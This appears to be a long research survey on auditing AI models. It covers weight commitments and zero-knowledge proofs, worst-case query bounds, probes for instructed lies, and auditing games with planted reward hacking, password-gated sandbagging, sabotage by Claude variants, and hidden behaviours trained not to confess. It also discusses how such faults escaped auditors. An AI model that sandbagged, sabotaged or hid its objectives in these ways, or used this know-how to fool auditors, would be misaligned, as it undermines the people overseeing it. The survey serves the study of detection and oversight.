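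A hash alone doesn't show that the committed weights produced the answers the public receives. Cai and colleagues suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement about the software and weights inside it. In their test of an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and by about 15% with one. Users then have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the developer has to agree to the arrangement.

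With zero-knowledge proofs, an auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware. The developer proves mathematically that an answer came from the committed weights, without revealing those weights. According to the 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

The commitment also has to cover more than the weights. The same study reports that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. A hash of Grok's weights would not have changed. No commitment would stop a model from behaving differently when a query looks like a test.

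The auditor doesn't need to see the weights for any of this, so Yan and Zhang's lower bound is a stronger argument for commitments than for white-box access.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Nobody disputes that queries alone cannot stop a developer from changing the model, but it is unclear whether a developer could do so without being caught. A controlled trial could test this. One team, knowing how the auditors work, would secretly send 1%, 5% or 20% of users to a quantised or fine-tuned version. The auditors would disguise their requests as ordinary traffic and receive token probabilities for only some of them. If they could detect nearly every change that affected the audited property from text alone, regulators could rely on ordinary queries and repeated audits. Otherwise, regulators would have good reason to require token probabilities or signed statements from the hardware.

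A second trial would run a leading commercial model in trusted execution environments, spread over many processors and under normal load. If the slowdown stayed at a few per cent, developers could no longer cite speed as a reason to refuse.

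## Do worst-case bounds describe real models?

The most discouraging bounds on audits concern models that nobody would build for customers, such as Angluin's chatbot with one dangerous form in a billion. They show that no auditor can guarantee success on every model in a class, but not how many queries an auditor needs for a chatbot trained on ordinary text.

One view is that the bounds are too pessimistic because real models have structure, so a chatbot's answer to one question is evidence about its answers to similar ones. Golowich and colleagues measured one such regularity, the approximately low rank of language models' logits. The opposing view is that such regularities describe a model's usual behaviour, while a safety auditor looks for exceptions. Safety training removes the failures that are easy to find, and a saboteur can plant a trigger that resembles nothing else, which is the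 case Srivastava's bounds cover. Researchers can compare the two views by auditing models with known faults.

### Trading access against queries

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments that varied three resources at once: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. They measured computing power by the size of the probe, a small network that turns what the auditor can see into a verdict. They trained 64 probes with different random seeds for each combination of resources and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If many queries with little access do as well as a few queries with more access, an auditor can trade one for the other.

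| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect false answers from the developer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

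For the classifiers, access began with the yes-or-no prediction, then expanded to include the logit and three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. For the language models, it began with the text of the reply, then expanded to include a summary of the token probabilities and the activations at six depths.

The classifiers in the first task take five numbers, one of which marks group membership, and the auditor estimates how much the average prediction differs between two groups. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The auditor is comparing two averages of the model's outputs, so it mainly needs enough outputs rather than more access.

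This supports the case for ordinary queries, but it doesn't test Yan and Zhang's lower bound, which concerns the hardest model in a class. The probe was trained on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps, and its score is an average over 253 others built in the same way. An auditor of a single commercial chatbot has no such family of models to train a probe on.

In the second task, the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender asked about one applicant might report the decision on another. Goyal and colleagues made these substitutions hard to notice by choosing the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the tests for a changed model. Here, AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false answer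 than to a randomly chosen honest one.

With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries the auditor made. A "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to, so the probe would have to learn the lender's whole model to detect the swap. On average, the logit added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is nearest the input and still contains details of the applicant that later layers have lost. Making more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

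Even with those gains, the average AUROC with full access is only about 0.69. The developer in this experiment also handed over the real activations for the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking activations across many layers is harder than flipping one answer, but the experiment did not test forged activations, and a developer willing to falsify answers might falsify activations too.

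### Lies told on instruction

The third task used language models of a realistic size. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. The table shows the average AUROC. The figure for 100 transcripts without hidden layers is derived from the reported gain of about 0.17.

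| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer raised AUROC more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But the tradeoff between layers and transcripts depended on the model. With the reply text alone, AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, and Mistral was the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. Access rules based on experiments with Gemma could therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

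AUROC doesn't measure the share of verdicts that are right, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can flag far more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. Suppose the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, it would catch about 72% of lies. In a million replies that include 100 lies, it would flag about 72 lies and about 10,000 honest replies.

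The probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In one kind, a model denies knowing something to a user who has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it gives such a user a different answer from its usual one. In a third, it misdescribes itself. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 catches only about 4% of lies when it flags 1% of honest replies.

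More resources sometimes made this worse. For the changed answers, the AUROC for Llama and Mistral was higher with token probabilities than with hidden layers, and it ended up near 0.5. Beyond about 560 transcripts, extra training data usually lowered performance on the new lies while raising it on the old ones. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were partly detecting traces of the instruction to lie. For Llama, the drop was smallest when the model described itself, a case where the system prompt can also tell it to lie.

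The results on instructed lies therefore show that large models contain structure an auditor can use, at least when the auditor has examples of the behaviour. They give much less reason to expect the same probe to catch a lie that the model tells without being instructed to. None of the three tasks includes a behaviour that appears on one input in a billion, so the experiments do not show whether auditors could find one.

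### Games with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in 2025. Their model's objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing whatever earns high scores in training instead of what users want, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed.

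This result comes from only four teams, though it is often cited as evidence for white-box access. If all four had been equally likely to fail and exactly one did, it would have been the team with the least access a quarter of the time. The teams with more access also had the training data, so their success does not show how much the weights alone would have helped.

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start over as often as needed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading activations and a search engine for the training data were both key to success. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar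 model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the auditors a harder opponent. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. Two of the five models did this unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the opposing team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

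The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes on the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also fine-tune the models, and classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

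The sandbagging models had learned to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored both models to full performance. It sometimes also improved the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from a single team, and they warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that sandbags for its own reasons. Still, the auditors could not reliably find a deliberately hidden conditional behaviour, even with far more than black-box access.

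Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report the opposite result for models that did not hide their faults. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher working from the results correctly identified all five models in two hours, even though in one test on outside users' coding tasks, two of the saboteurs sabotaged flagrantly in under 1% of their responses.

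The automated tester's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had flagged clear evidence against the other two, but averaging thousands of transcripts hid it, and the researcher recovered it by reading the most suspicious ones. In this case, the tester had made enough queries, and the difficulty was in reading the answers.

### Hundreds of test models

AI auditors also make it possible to compare many models and tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

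| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus activations altered to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus fixed opening words for the reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus the model's guesses at what a user would write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

For the last three, a second language model also supplied varied prompts. Without them, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

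Sheshadri and colleagues call the three most successful tools black-box because they do not use activations. But one of them fixes a reply's opening words, which requires control over sampling, and the other two require an interface that accepts text outside the usual conversation format. The results therefore support giving auditors more control over sampling, and are less favourable to ordinary queries than the label "black-box" suggests.

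One of the hidden behaviours had a trigger, in that the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Training had made the trigger likely to appear in the user messages the model generated, so the agent did not have to guess it from among all possible inputs.

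Such traces depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and on these models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These rates also reflect the agent's skill. In some runs, a tool displayed features about programming tests, which were relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

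*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) varied both access and the number of queries. Each of its 720 small language models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about one to four of ten listed facts. An AI auditor saw the decisions on ten random examples and predicted the rest. Without explanations from the model, the auditor was right 75.0% of the time, and the best gradient-based method raised this to 79.7%. The advantage was about ten percentage points with only three examples and shrank with more examples, so queries could partly replace access.

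Knowing the form of the rule also helped. A simple program assumed the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1% without using the model's internals. On models trained to give misleading explanations, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as the best gradient method, so a small hypothesis class helped nearly as much as access to the weights. But for rules that used four facts, every method scored around 60% or less, which is little better than guessing.

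In all these games, a planted fault may not resemble one that arises by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models because the originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the rules also tended to become easier to find with the logit lens, which reads a model's middle layers as if they were its last. A white-box tool may therefore have performed badly in the original test partly because the training had damaged the models.

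Wang and colleagues also planted biases about race, gender or age in medical models and audited 163 of them. Auditors found racial bias the easiest to detect and age bias the hardest. All three white-box tools helped with race, but altering activations to encourage honesty made the results worse for age. Auditing by text alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning. No single level of access was best, even though the same researchers had planted all the biases in copies of the same model.

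### Forecasting the worst reply

If a model's risks follow a regular pattern, an auditor may be able to predict a failure that no test has produced. Jones and colleagues rely on such a pattern when they fit a straight line to the ten riskiest questions in a test. They first convert each question's probability p of a harmful reply to a score, −ln(−ln p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls linearly as the score rises.

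The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows. One, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line.

Suppose that, among 1,000 test questions about painkillers, the riskiest has a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing a lethal recommendation and the tenth riskiest has a 10⁻⁶ probability. About one question in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth, so the highest probability in a sample of 100 should be roughly 10⁻⁶. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 therefore shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in questions shrinks the exponent by the same factor.

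| Number of questions | Highest probability of a lethal recommendation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all their settings, forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. Fitting a bell curve to all the questions' scores produced forecasts that were typically off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Forecasts of how many questions would exceed a given level of risk were typically off by a factor of only six or seven.

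Most of these tests used token probabilities to measure how likely one fixed sentence or keyword was. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each question and checked whether each reply contained key information about the substance. The typical error in that test was a factor of about 1.5, but it covered only one model and 10,000 questions. The largest extrapolations in the study were about a thousandfold, and a popular chatbot would need a much larger one.

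Angell and colleagues later tested a similar forecast with better measurements of each question's risk. They used 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests to estimate how likely the riskiest unseen wording was to exceed various levels of risk, and found good agreement with the other 70%. If they divided the wordings at random, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions in both parts, so they did not test the forecast on new subjects, which would have been more demanding.

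The rewordings also give some support to the view that accidental failures are not isolated. When given a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4 had an estimated five in a trillion chance of giving a harmful reply. The estimate rose to 1.5 in a thousand for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings. An auditor who tried only the original wording would have missed the problem, but one who tried a few dozen rewordings and sampled each a few thousand times would probably have found it.

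The forecast fails if a hidden trigger is too rare to appear in the test. Suppose one in a million questions about painkillers contains a phrase that always makes the chatbot recommend a lethal dose. The test of 1,000 questions has a 0.1% chance of including the phrase, so the forecast almost certainly stays as it is in the table. For a million questions, it puts the highest probability at about 1 in 15. But a million real questions have a 63% chance of including the phrase, and if they do, the highest probability is 1.

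Other methods for rare events also assume that risk rises gradually. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a small probability into a series of larger ones. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it might find the tenth of activations that come closest to producing the target output, then the closest tenth of those, and so on for nine rounds. This works only if the auditor can measure partial progress. Angluin's chatbot gives the same answer to every form but one, so an auditor who sees only its answers can't tell which forms are closer to the exception.

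### Measuring how the cost grows with rarity

The results so far support the optimistic view for faults that affect many inputs or leave traces in how the model writes, and the pessimistic view for faults that a capable opponent has trained the model to hide. The worst-case bounds are true for both kinds, but they seem to be a good guide to the difficulty of an audit only for deliberately hidden faults. It is still unclear which kind is more common among the dangerous behaviours of commercial models, because nearly all the evidence comes from faults that researchers planted.

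A larger auditing game could measure this directly. Researchers would plant the same dangerous behaviour in many copies of a large model, with triggers that range in frequency from one question in 100 to one in a billion. Some triggers would be natural, such as a brand name or a medical condition, and others would be random strings. The researchers would also include harmless copies to measure how often the auditors raised false alarms. They would randomly assign the auditors a level of access and a query budget, and separately vary who received the training data.

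If auditors needed about ten times as many queries whenever a trigger became ten times rarer, the worst-case bounds would describe these models well. If the number of queries rose much more slowly for natural triggers, auditors would be exploiting structure that the bounds leave out. The random strings would show whether any of that structure remains after a deliberate attempt to remove it, and whether access to the weights then helps.

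Such a game would need far more than four teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 75% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 58 independent attempts at each level of access. AI agents could make these attempts, and a smaller number of human teams could check whether the agents' results carry over to people.

The game should also include faults that nobody planted. Developers could supply old versions of their models whose serious faults were discovered only after release, and auditors who had not heard of those faults could try to find them. If ordinary queries exposed most of them at a realistic cost, regulators would have less reason to base access rules on the worst case.

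## Must a thorough audit reveal the model?

Someone auditing a model and someone copying it both learn about it by sending it inputs and keeping the answers. If a thorough audit needs as many answers as a copy does, a developer can't allow the audit without risking a copy. How much the two overlap depends on the size of the model, what the auditor asks, and how much of each answer the auditor keeps.

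### Audit budgets and copying budgets

| Task | Who does it | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Recover a logistic regression with 10 features from its probabilities | Copyist | 11 |
| Estimate one rate to within five points | Auditor | 738 |
| See a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies | Auditor | 2,995 |
| Copy a small image classifier to 92% accuracy, using half its training images | Copyist | about 25,000 |
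| Distil Claude (DeepSeek's reported exchanges) | Copyist | more than 150,000 |
| See a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies | Auditor | about 3 million |
| Distil Claude (MiniMax's reported exchanges) | Copyist | more than 13 million |
| See a behaviour that occurs once in a billion replies | Auditor | about 3 billion |

For the smallest models, copying takes fewer queries than auditing. An auditor who sees 738 probabilities from a lender's logistic regression has 67 times as many as needed to reconstruct the model. For a large language model, estimating one rate takes about half a per cent of DeepSeek's reported query volume. Only a search for rare behaviour requires as many queries as developers complain about.

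How much a rival could learn from the answers depends on their content as well as their number. Three million replies to questions about painkillers might help train a rival's model to write about painkillers, but they would do little to improve its coding, which was a main target of the largest reported campaigns. The auditor also may not need whole replies. If 20 tokens are enough to tell whether a reply recommends a lethal dose, three million replies come to 60 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to 150 million.

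The developer could also run the auditor's judge next to the model and return only its verdicts. If one reply in a million is dangerous, three million yes-or-no verdicts carry about 64 bits of information, roughly as much as four tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000. But the auditor could not check the judge's verdicts for mistakes. When Treutlein and colleagues planted three saboteurs among versions of Claude, the automatic summary missed two, and a researcher caught those two by reading transcripts.

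Audits of dangerous abilities overlap much more with attempts to copy a model. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, an auditor has it write programs and use tools, often with its reasoning visible. Distillers want this same material. If each attempt ran to 100,000 tokens, 1,500 attempts would produce as much text as DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges.

### Audits that avoid rebuilding the model

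Ajarra and Basu look for a way to audit small models for bias without reconstructing them. They compare three methods of measuring how much a lender's acceptance rates differ between groups of people.

An auditor can measure the gap by rebuilding the model. The auditor starts with a hypothesis class, queries the model on applicants about whom the remaining candidate models disagree, and computes the gap from any candidate that fits all the answers. The number of queries grows with the complexity of the class, and the auditor ends up with a copy of the model.

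With direct estimation, the auditor compares acceptance rates in random samples from each group, so the number of queries doesn't depend on the class. The method doesn't show where the gap comes from, and the lender still reveals every decision.

Ajarra and Basu's own method uses cross-group queries. The auditor submits one applicant from each group, and the lender returns only the differences between its decisions. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the lender accepts only the first applicant, −1 if it accepts only the second, and 0 if it treats both alike. The average answer equals the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, however the auditor pairs the applicants, because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the second group's average decision from the first's.

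The auditor can also sort the answers by a feature such as income to see where the lender treats the groups most differently. In data on criminal defendants, Ajarra and Basu found larger disparities for non-Caucasian people with several arrests.

To save queries, the auditor keeps a list of candidate rules for the differences and asks only about pairs on which those rules disagree. The number of queries then depends on the inter-group star number, s, which is the size of the largest set of pairs for which some rule's answer on any one pair can be changed without changing its answers on the others. For Angluin's chatbot, the ordinary star number is about a billion if the chatbot may also be safe on every form.

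Ajarra and Basu prove that the auditor needs on the order of at least min(s, 1/(2ε)) comparisons in the worst case, where s is the star number and ε is the share of pairs on which the final rule may be wrong. If ε is smaller than 1/s, about s comparisons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01, the minimum is about 3 for a star number of 3 and about 50 for an infinite one. A class with an infinite star number can still be learned, but choosing the queries carefully helps little in the worst case.

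Ajarra and Basu then argue that the differences can be much easier to learn than the model itself, but their example is mistaken. In it, applicants are points on a plane, and each model separates accepted from rejected applicants with a straight line through a fixed point. They take the star number of these models to be infinite, and prove that the inter-group star number is 3 if each applicant can be paired only with one particular applicant from the other group.

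The star number of these models is 2. As the line turns about its fixed point, it passes over the applicants one after another, so only the first one it reaches in each direction can change sides alone. The star number is infinite for lines that can also shift sideways, because such a line can cut off any single point on a circle.

If the auditor may pair any two applicants, learning the comparisons becomes harder than learning the model. Two nearby applicants get different decisions only when the line passes between them. The auditor can place any number of such pairs around the fixed point so that each pair has a line that separates it and no other pair, which makes the inter-group star number infinite. Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that their result depends on restricting the pairs.

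A simpler example does support the general claim. If every candidate model ignores sex and the auditor pairs each woman with an otherwise identical man, every difference is 0. The auditor knows this without making any queries, and so would learn nothing new from the audit.

The experiments are more encouraging. They covered linear models, random forests and small neural networks, trained on data about defendants, borrowers and students. After 1,000 queries, the cross-group method generally had a smaller error than the other two methods, although rebuilding the model was almost exact when it found the right model in a finite list. On the data about defendants, the cross-group method's error was about 0.00002 and that of Yan and Zhang's method was 0.00005, but this difference is too small to matter to a regulator. The cross-group method also exposed fewer individual decisions than rebuilding.

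### What a difference gives away

If the difference between the decisions on two applicants is 0, the lender may have accepted both or rejected both. A difference of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions. Suppose each pair has one randomly chosen applicant from each group. If the lender accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other, 52% of pairs reveal both decisions. At 90% and 10%, 82% do, so in these examples the less fair lender reveals more of its model.

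More groups make this worse, because the answer hides the decisions only when the lender makes the same decision for every applicant in the query. With six groups and even odds of acceptance, that happens on average once in 32 queries.

An auditor who wanted to copy the model could also get around the protection. Once an answer shows that the lender rejects a particular man, the auditor can pair him with one woman after another, and each difference reveals the decision on that woman. The lender can prevent this by fixing the pairs in advance and using each person only once. Ajarra and Basu require the auditor to fix how the pairs are drawn before the audit starts, but they don't require that each person appear only once.

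Even without such tricks, the reduction in information is modest. If each person has an even chance of acceptance, one comparison between two people reveals 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for two separate decisions.

Ajarra and Basu's second argument for confidentiality is a proof that a problem facing a copyist is NP-complete. The copyist has a finite list of candidate models, a list of permitted comparisons, and a budget. The problem is to decide whether some set of comparisons within the budget would identify the right model, whichever candidate it is. This is as hard as the minimum test cover problem, which is like choosing the fewest medical tests that can tell every pair of diseases apart.

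This protects the model less than it seems to, because it concerns finding the smallest selection in the worst case. A copyist willing to use more than the minimum can repeatedly choose the comparison that separates the most remaining pairs of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, this standard method needs at most about 14 times the minimum number of comparisons.

In the proof, every candidate model accepts the first applicant in each pair, so the difference between the two decisions reveals the decision on the second. Copying the model would be just as hard for someone who saw every decision individually, which means the difficulty also doesn't come from hiding anything.

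Protecting an audit against false answers also weakens confidentiality, because the auditor has to see more of the lender's decisions. In the version of Ajarra and Basu's method for a lender who sometimes lies, the auditor replaces each comparison with several similar ones and takes the most common answer. If up to a fifth of the answers may be false, the settings in their experiments call for replacing each of an audit's 100 comparisons with 62 similar ones.

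### When the developer helps with the checking

In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked whether checking a claim about what can be learned from data takes less data than doing the learning. In their setting, a prover who may be dishonest offers a rule and claims that it is nearly as accurate as the best rule in some class. A verifier has to accept good rules and reject bad ones.

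For one class with VC dimension d, checking provably takes on the order of √d examples, while learning takes on the order of d. With d = 10,000, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. For functions with only a few large Fourier coefficients, the prover uses chosen queries to find the coefficients, and the verifier can check them with random examples alone. But for another class, checking takes almost as many examples as learning. Nobody knows which case is closer to a large language model.

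This kind of checking is efficient but not confidential, because the prover hands over the rule. A zero-knowledge proof avoids handing it over, because it reveals only that the claim is true. A developer could commit to its weights, receive 738 questions, and prove that the committed model refused exactly 90 of them. The auditor would learn one number between 0 and 738, which is less than 10 bits of information.

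To do this, the developer has to prove that it ran the model correctly, and such proofs have become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which proves that a committed model produced a given response. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models whose weights are already public. The table compares both with zkLLM, a 2024 system. The tests used different hardware and text lengths.

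| System | Model (parameters) | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion) | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

The FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a different way of checking a model's answers. FlashProve is more efficient when it processes many requests at once. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor, in batches of 24. At that speed, 738 questions and replies of up to 1,024 tokens each would take under two hours. Three million would take about 320 days, or a little over three days on 100 processors.

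Pogorelec (2026) reports that FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That would be too high for every customer's question, but may be acceptable for an audit. The developer also has to commit to the weights once, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters in *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

Proofs that do not hide the weights could expose a secret model. Each Sable proof reveals some numbers computed from the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal closed weights completely. An audit that measures one rate would need far fewer proofs than that, but a search for rare behaviour would not. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster check that takes the auditor about 12 milliseconds, but the developer has to disclose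 some of the weights each time.

These systems also have limits that matter to an auditor. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser standard, and neither setting checks random sampling. Both FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so every step has one exact result. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original only 86% of the time. A proof from either system therefore describes the public chatbot only if the developer also serves the whole-number version to the public.

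A proof about a refusal rate must also cover the judge that decides what counts as a refusal. If the judge is another language model, the developer has to prove that it ran that model correctly too. Researchers have produced proofs of test results for smaller models, but the figures for FlashProve and Sable cover only the model's own computation. The auditor would also be unable to read the replies and notice something nobody had thought to count.

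### Deep access that does not let the weights leave

An auditor who needs activations, gradients or fine-tuning may not need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any process on a model but not copy its parameters. This access permits every white-box test they list, and it prevents theft of the weights if the developer's interface also limits the raw activations and gradients it returns. But the auditor has to trust that the interface ran the test on the right model and returned the true result.

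Auditors can also work on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues point to practices from other industries, such as document review rooms, escorts, screening of staff and a ban on wireless connections. These measures make it hard to take away weights or large collections of answers. They also leave the auditor dependent on the developer for machines, working hours and permission to take notes out of the building.

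A limit on outgoing data protects the weights with less supervision. Rinberg reports that Anthropic has adopted such limits because weights are so much larger than text. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes. A limit of 100 megabytes would let an auditor take out 25,000 replies but less than 1% of the weights. It would do little to prevent distillation, because 25,000 well-chosen replies may be useful for training another model.

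The guards could work for someone other than the developer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitored facility that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. Inspectors check that the equipment is wired and installed correctly, and neither side has to trust the other's chips. An auditor working there would depend less on the developer, but somebody would have to build and guard the facility.

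A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, can protect both sides. The developer puts in the weights, the auditor puts in the tests, and only the agreed results come out. This prevents the auditor from copying the weights and the developer from seeing the tests, which may make the auditor more independent. But both sides have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and Nvidia does not claim that its H100 enclaves protect against sophisticated physical attacks. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

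Logs and caps on queries are the most direct protection against distillation, because logs expose unusual requests and caps limit how much someone could extract with a stolen password. But a cap of 10,000 queries would leave the auditor unlikely to see any behaviour much rarer than one in 3,000. Logs also show the developer which questions the auditor asks, and the developer can then train the next version to handle them. Auditors check that the public gets the same model by posing as ordinary customers, which they can't do from a named account. An independent party could keep the log and show it to the developer only if the auditor broke the agreed rules.

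Contracts can address risks that technical measures can't. Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another without copying any files. A contract can forbid the auditor to train models on the model's answers or to work for a rival for some time afterwards. Charnock and colleagues also list safeguards such as accounts that expire automatically and rules that give each auditor only the information their role requires. A contract deters theft but does not prevent it. A confidentiality clause can also let the developer suppress an embarrassing result unless the contract guarantees the right to publish.

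### Measuring what an audit gives away

Nobody seems to have measured how much the record of a real audit would help someone copy the model, although a simple experiment could test it. A developer would give one team the complete record of an audit and another team the same number of tokens bought through ordinary customer accounts. Each team would train a copy of the same open model on what it received, and the developer would compare how much the two copies improved. Repeating the test with text alone, with token probabilities and with full reasoning would show which kinds of access add to the risk of copying.

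If the audit record were no more useful for copying the model than the customers' text, developers would have little reason to refuse that kind of access on those grounds. If audits of coding or cyberattacks were much more useful for copying than audits of medical advice, they would need stricter protection.

A second experiment would measure how many more faults auditors miss because of the protections. Auditors would look for planted faults in the same models, some with raw activations and complete transcripts, and others through an interface that returned only test results. If both groups found about the same number of faults, a thorough audit would not have to reveal the model. If the group using the interface missed many more, regulators would have to decide how much secrecy a developer should give up for a better audit.

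## What access auditors have at the end of 2026

Lawmakers and developers are already setting the terms of auditors' access. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but the requirement starts only in 2028. Until then, auditors in the United States depend mostly on what developers agree to show them.

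### What the laws and codes require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor determines whether the company complied with the law's safety requirements, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks and following it. The law does not require the auditor to test how the models behave.

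The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of the company's published safety documents. The audit clause does not mention queries, token probabilities, weights or working time, and it is unclear whether a model counts as "materials". Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before releasing any model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can confirm from the company's records that someone ran the test. But the auditor might have to query the model to find out whether the test would have detected a dangerous one, and the company could object that this goes beyond checking compliance.

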